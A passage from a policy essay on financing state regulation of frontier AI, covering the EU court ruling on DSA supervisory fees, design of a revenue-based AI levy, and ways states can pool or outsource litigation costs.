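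Meta and TikTok sued over their 2023 bills for the fee, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled both. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in its decisions to each company. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on the two cases, explains that the method belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the Commission makes under powers the law gives it. The judges found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and they kept the bills in effect for up to twelve months after the judgments become final so that the Commission could correct its mistake.

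Meta expected to owe about €11 million in DSA fees for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). It earns that in less than an hour, so a company that size can find even a trivial charge worth suing over. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat have since filed new cases, objecting to how the Commission counts users and to its use of group-wide profits.

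An AI levy should therefore have its formula in the statute, so that companies cannot claim the regulator used the wrong procedure to set it. It should also not be capped by profit, as the EU's is, because a company without net income would owe nothing. Anthropic, for example, reported a loss for the first nine months of 2026. A levy of 0.05 percent of revenue would raise about $34 million a year from Anthropic alone at its third-quarter rate, more than twice what California's budget adds each year for its cases against the federal government.

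A regulator that depends on a few companies for its income may become reluctant to upset them. Fixing the fee amounts in law, as Congress did with the FDA's tobacco fees, removes most of that pressure. The statute should also let the regulator spend the fees on defending its rules in court. In California, a levy that exceeds the reasonable cost of regulating counts as a tax and needs a two-thirds vote of the legislature. Companies would probably argue that defending a statute is not part of that cost.

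### Sharing and hiring lawyers

States can also pool money for litigation. In their 1998 settlement with the states, tobacco companies paid $50 million into a fund that attorneys general could use for enforcement and lawsuits over tobacco. California, New York and Illinois could set up a smaller fund for their frontier AI laws and share technical experts. If one expert cost $900,000, about what Kentucky agreed to pay in its social media cases, each state would pay $300,000.

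Outside lawyers can cost less than government ones. Uruguay hired a Washington law firm, fought its case to the end and spent US$10.3 million. Australia relied mainly on its own lawyers, won before the tribunal reached the main issues and spent about US$18 million. Australia also gained a team that could handle the next case, but a state that expects only one AI lawsuit may spend less by hiring a firm that already knows the subject.

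Charities can also help pay for lawyers. Sydney Business Insights credits the Bloomberg Foundation with paying Uruguay's legal costs and doubts that the country could have defended itself otherwise. Since 2017 a centre at New York University has used money from Michael Bloomberg's charity to pay for lawyers who work on environmental cases in state attorneys general's offices. Critics object that private donors should not influence which cases a state's lawyers pursue. The objection would be stronger in AI, because some of the largest donors to AI safety work have also invested in AI developers. A state that accepts such money should publish the donors' names and keep its own lawyers in charge of the case.
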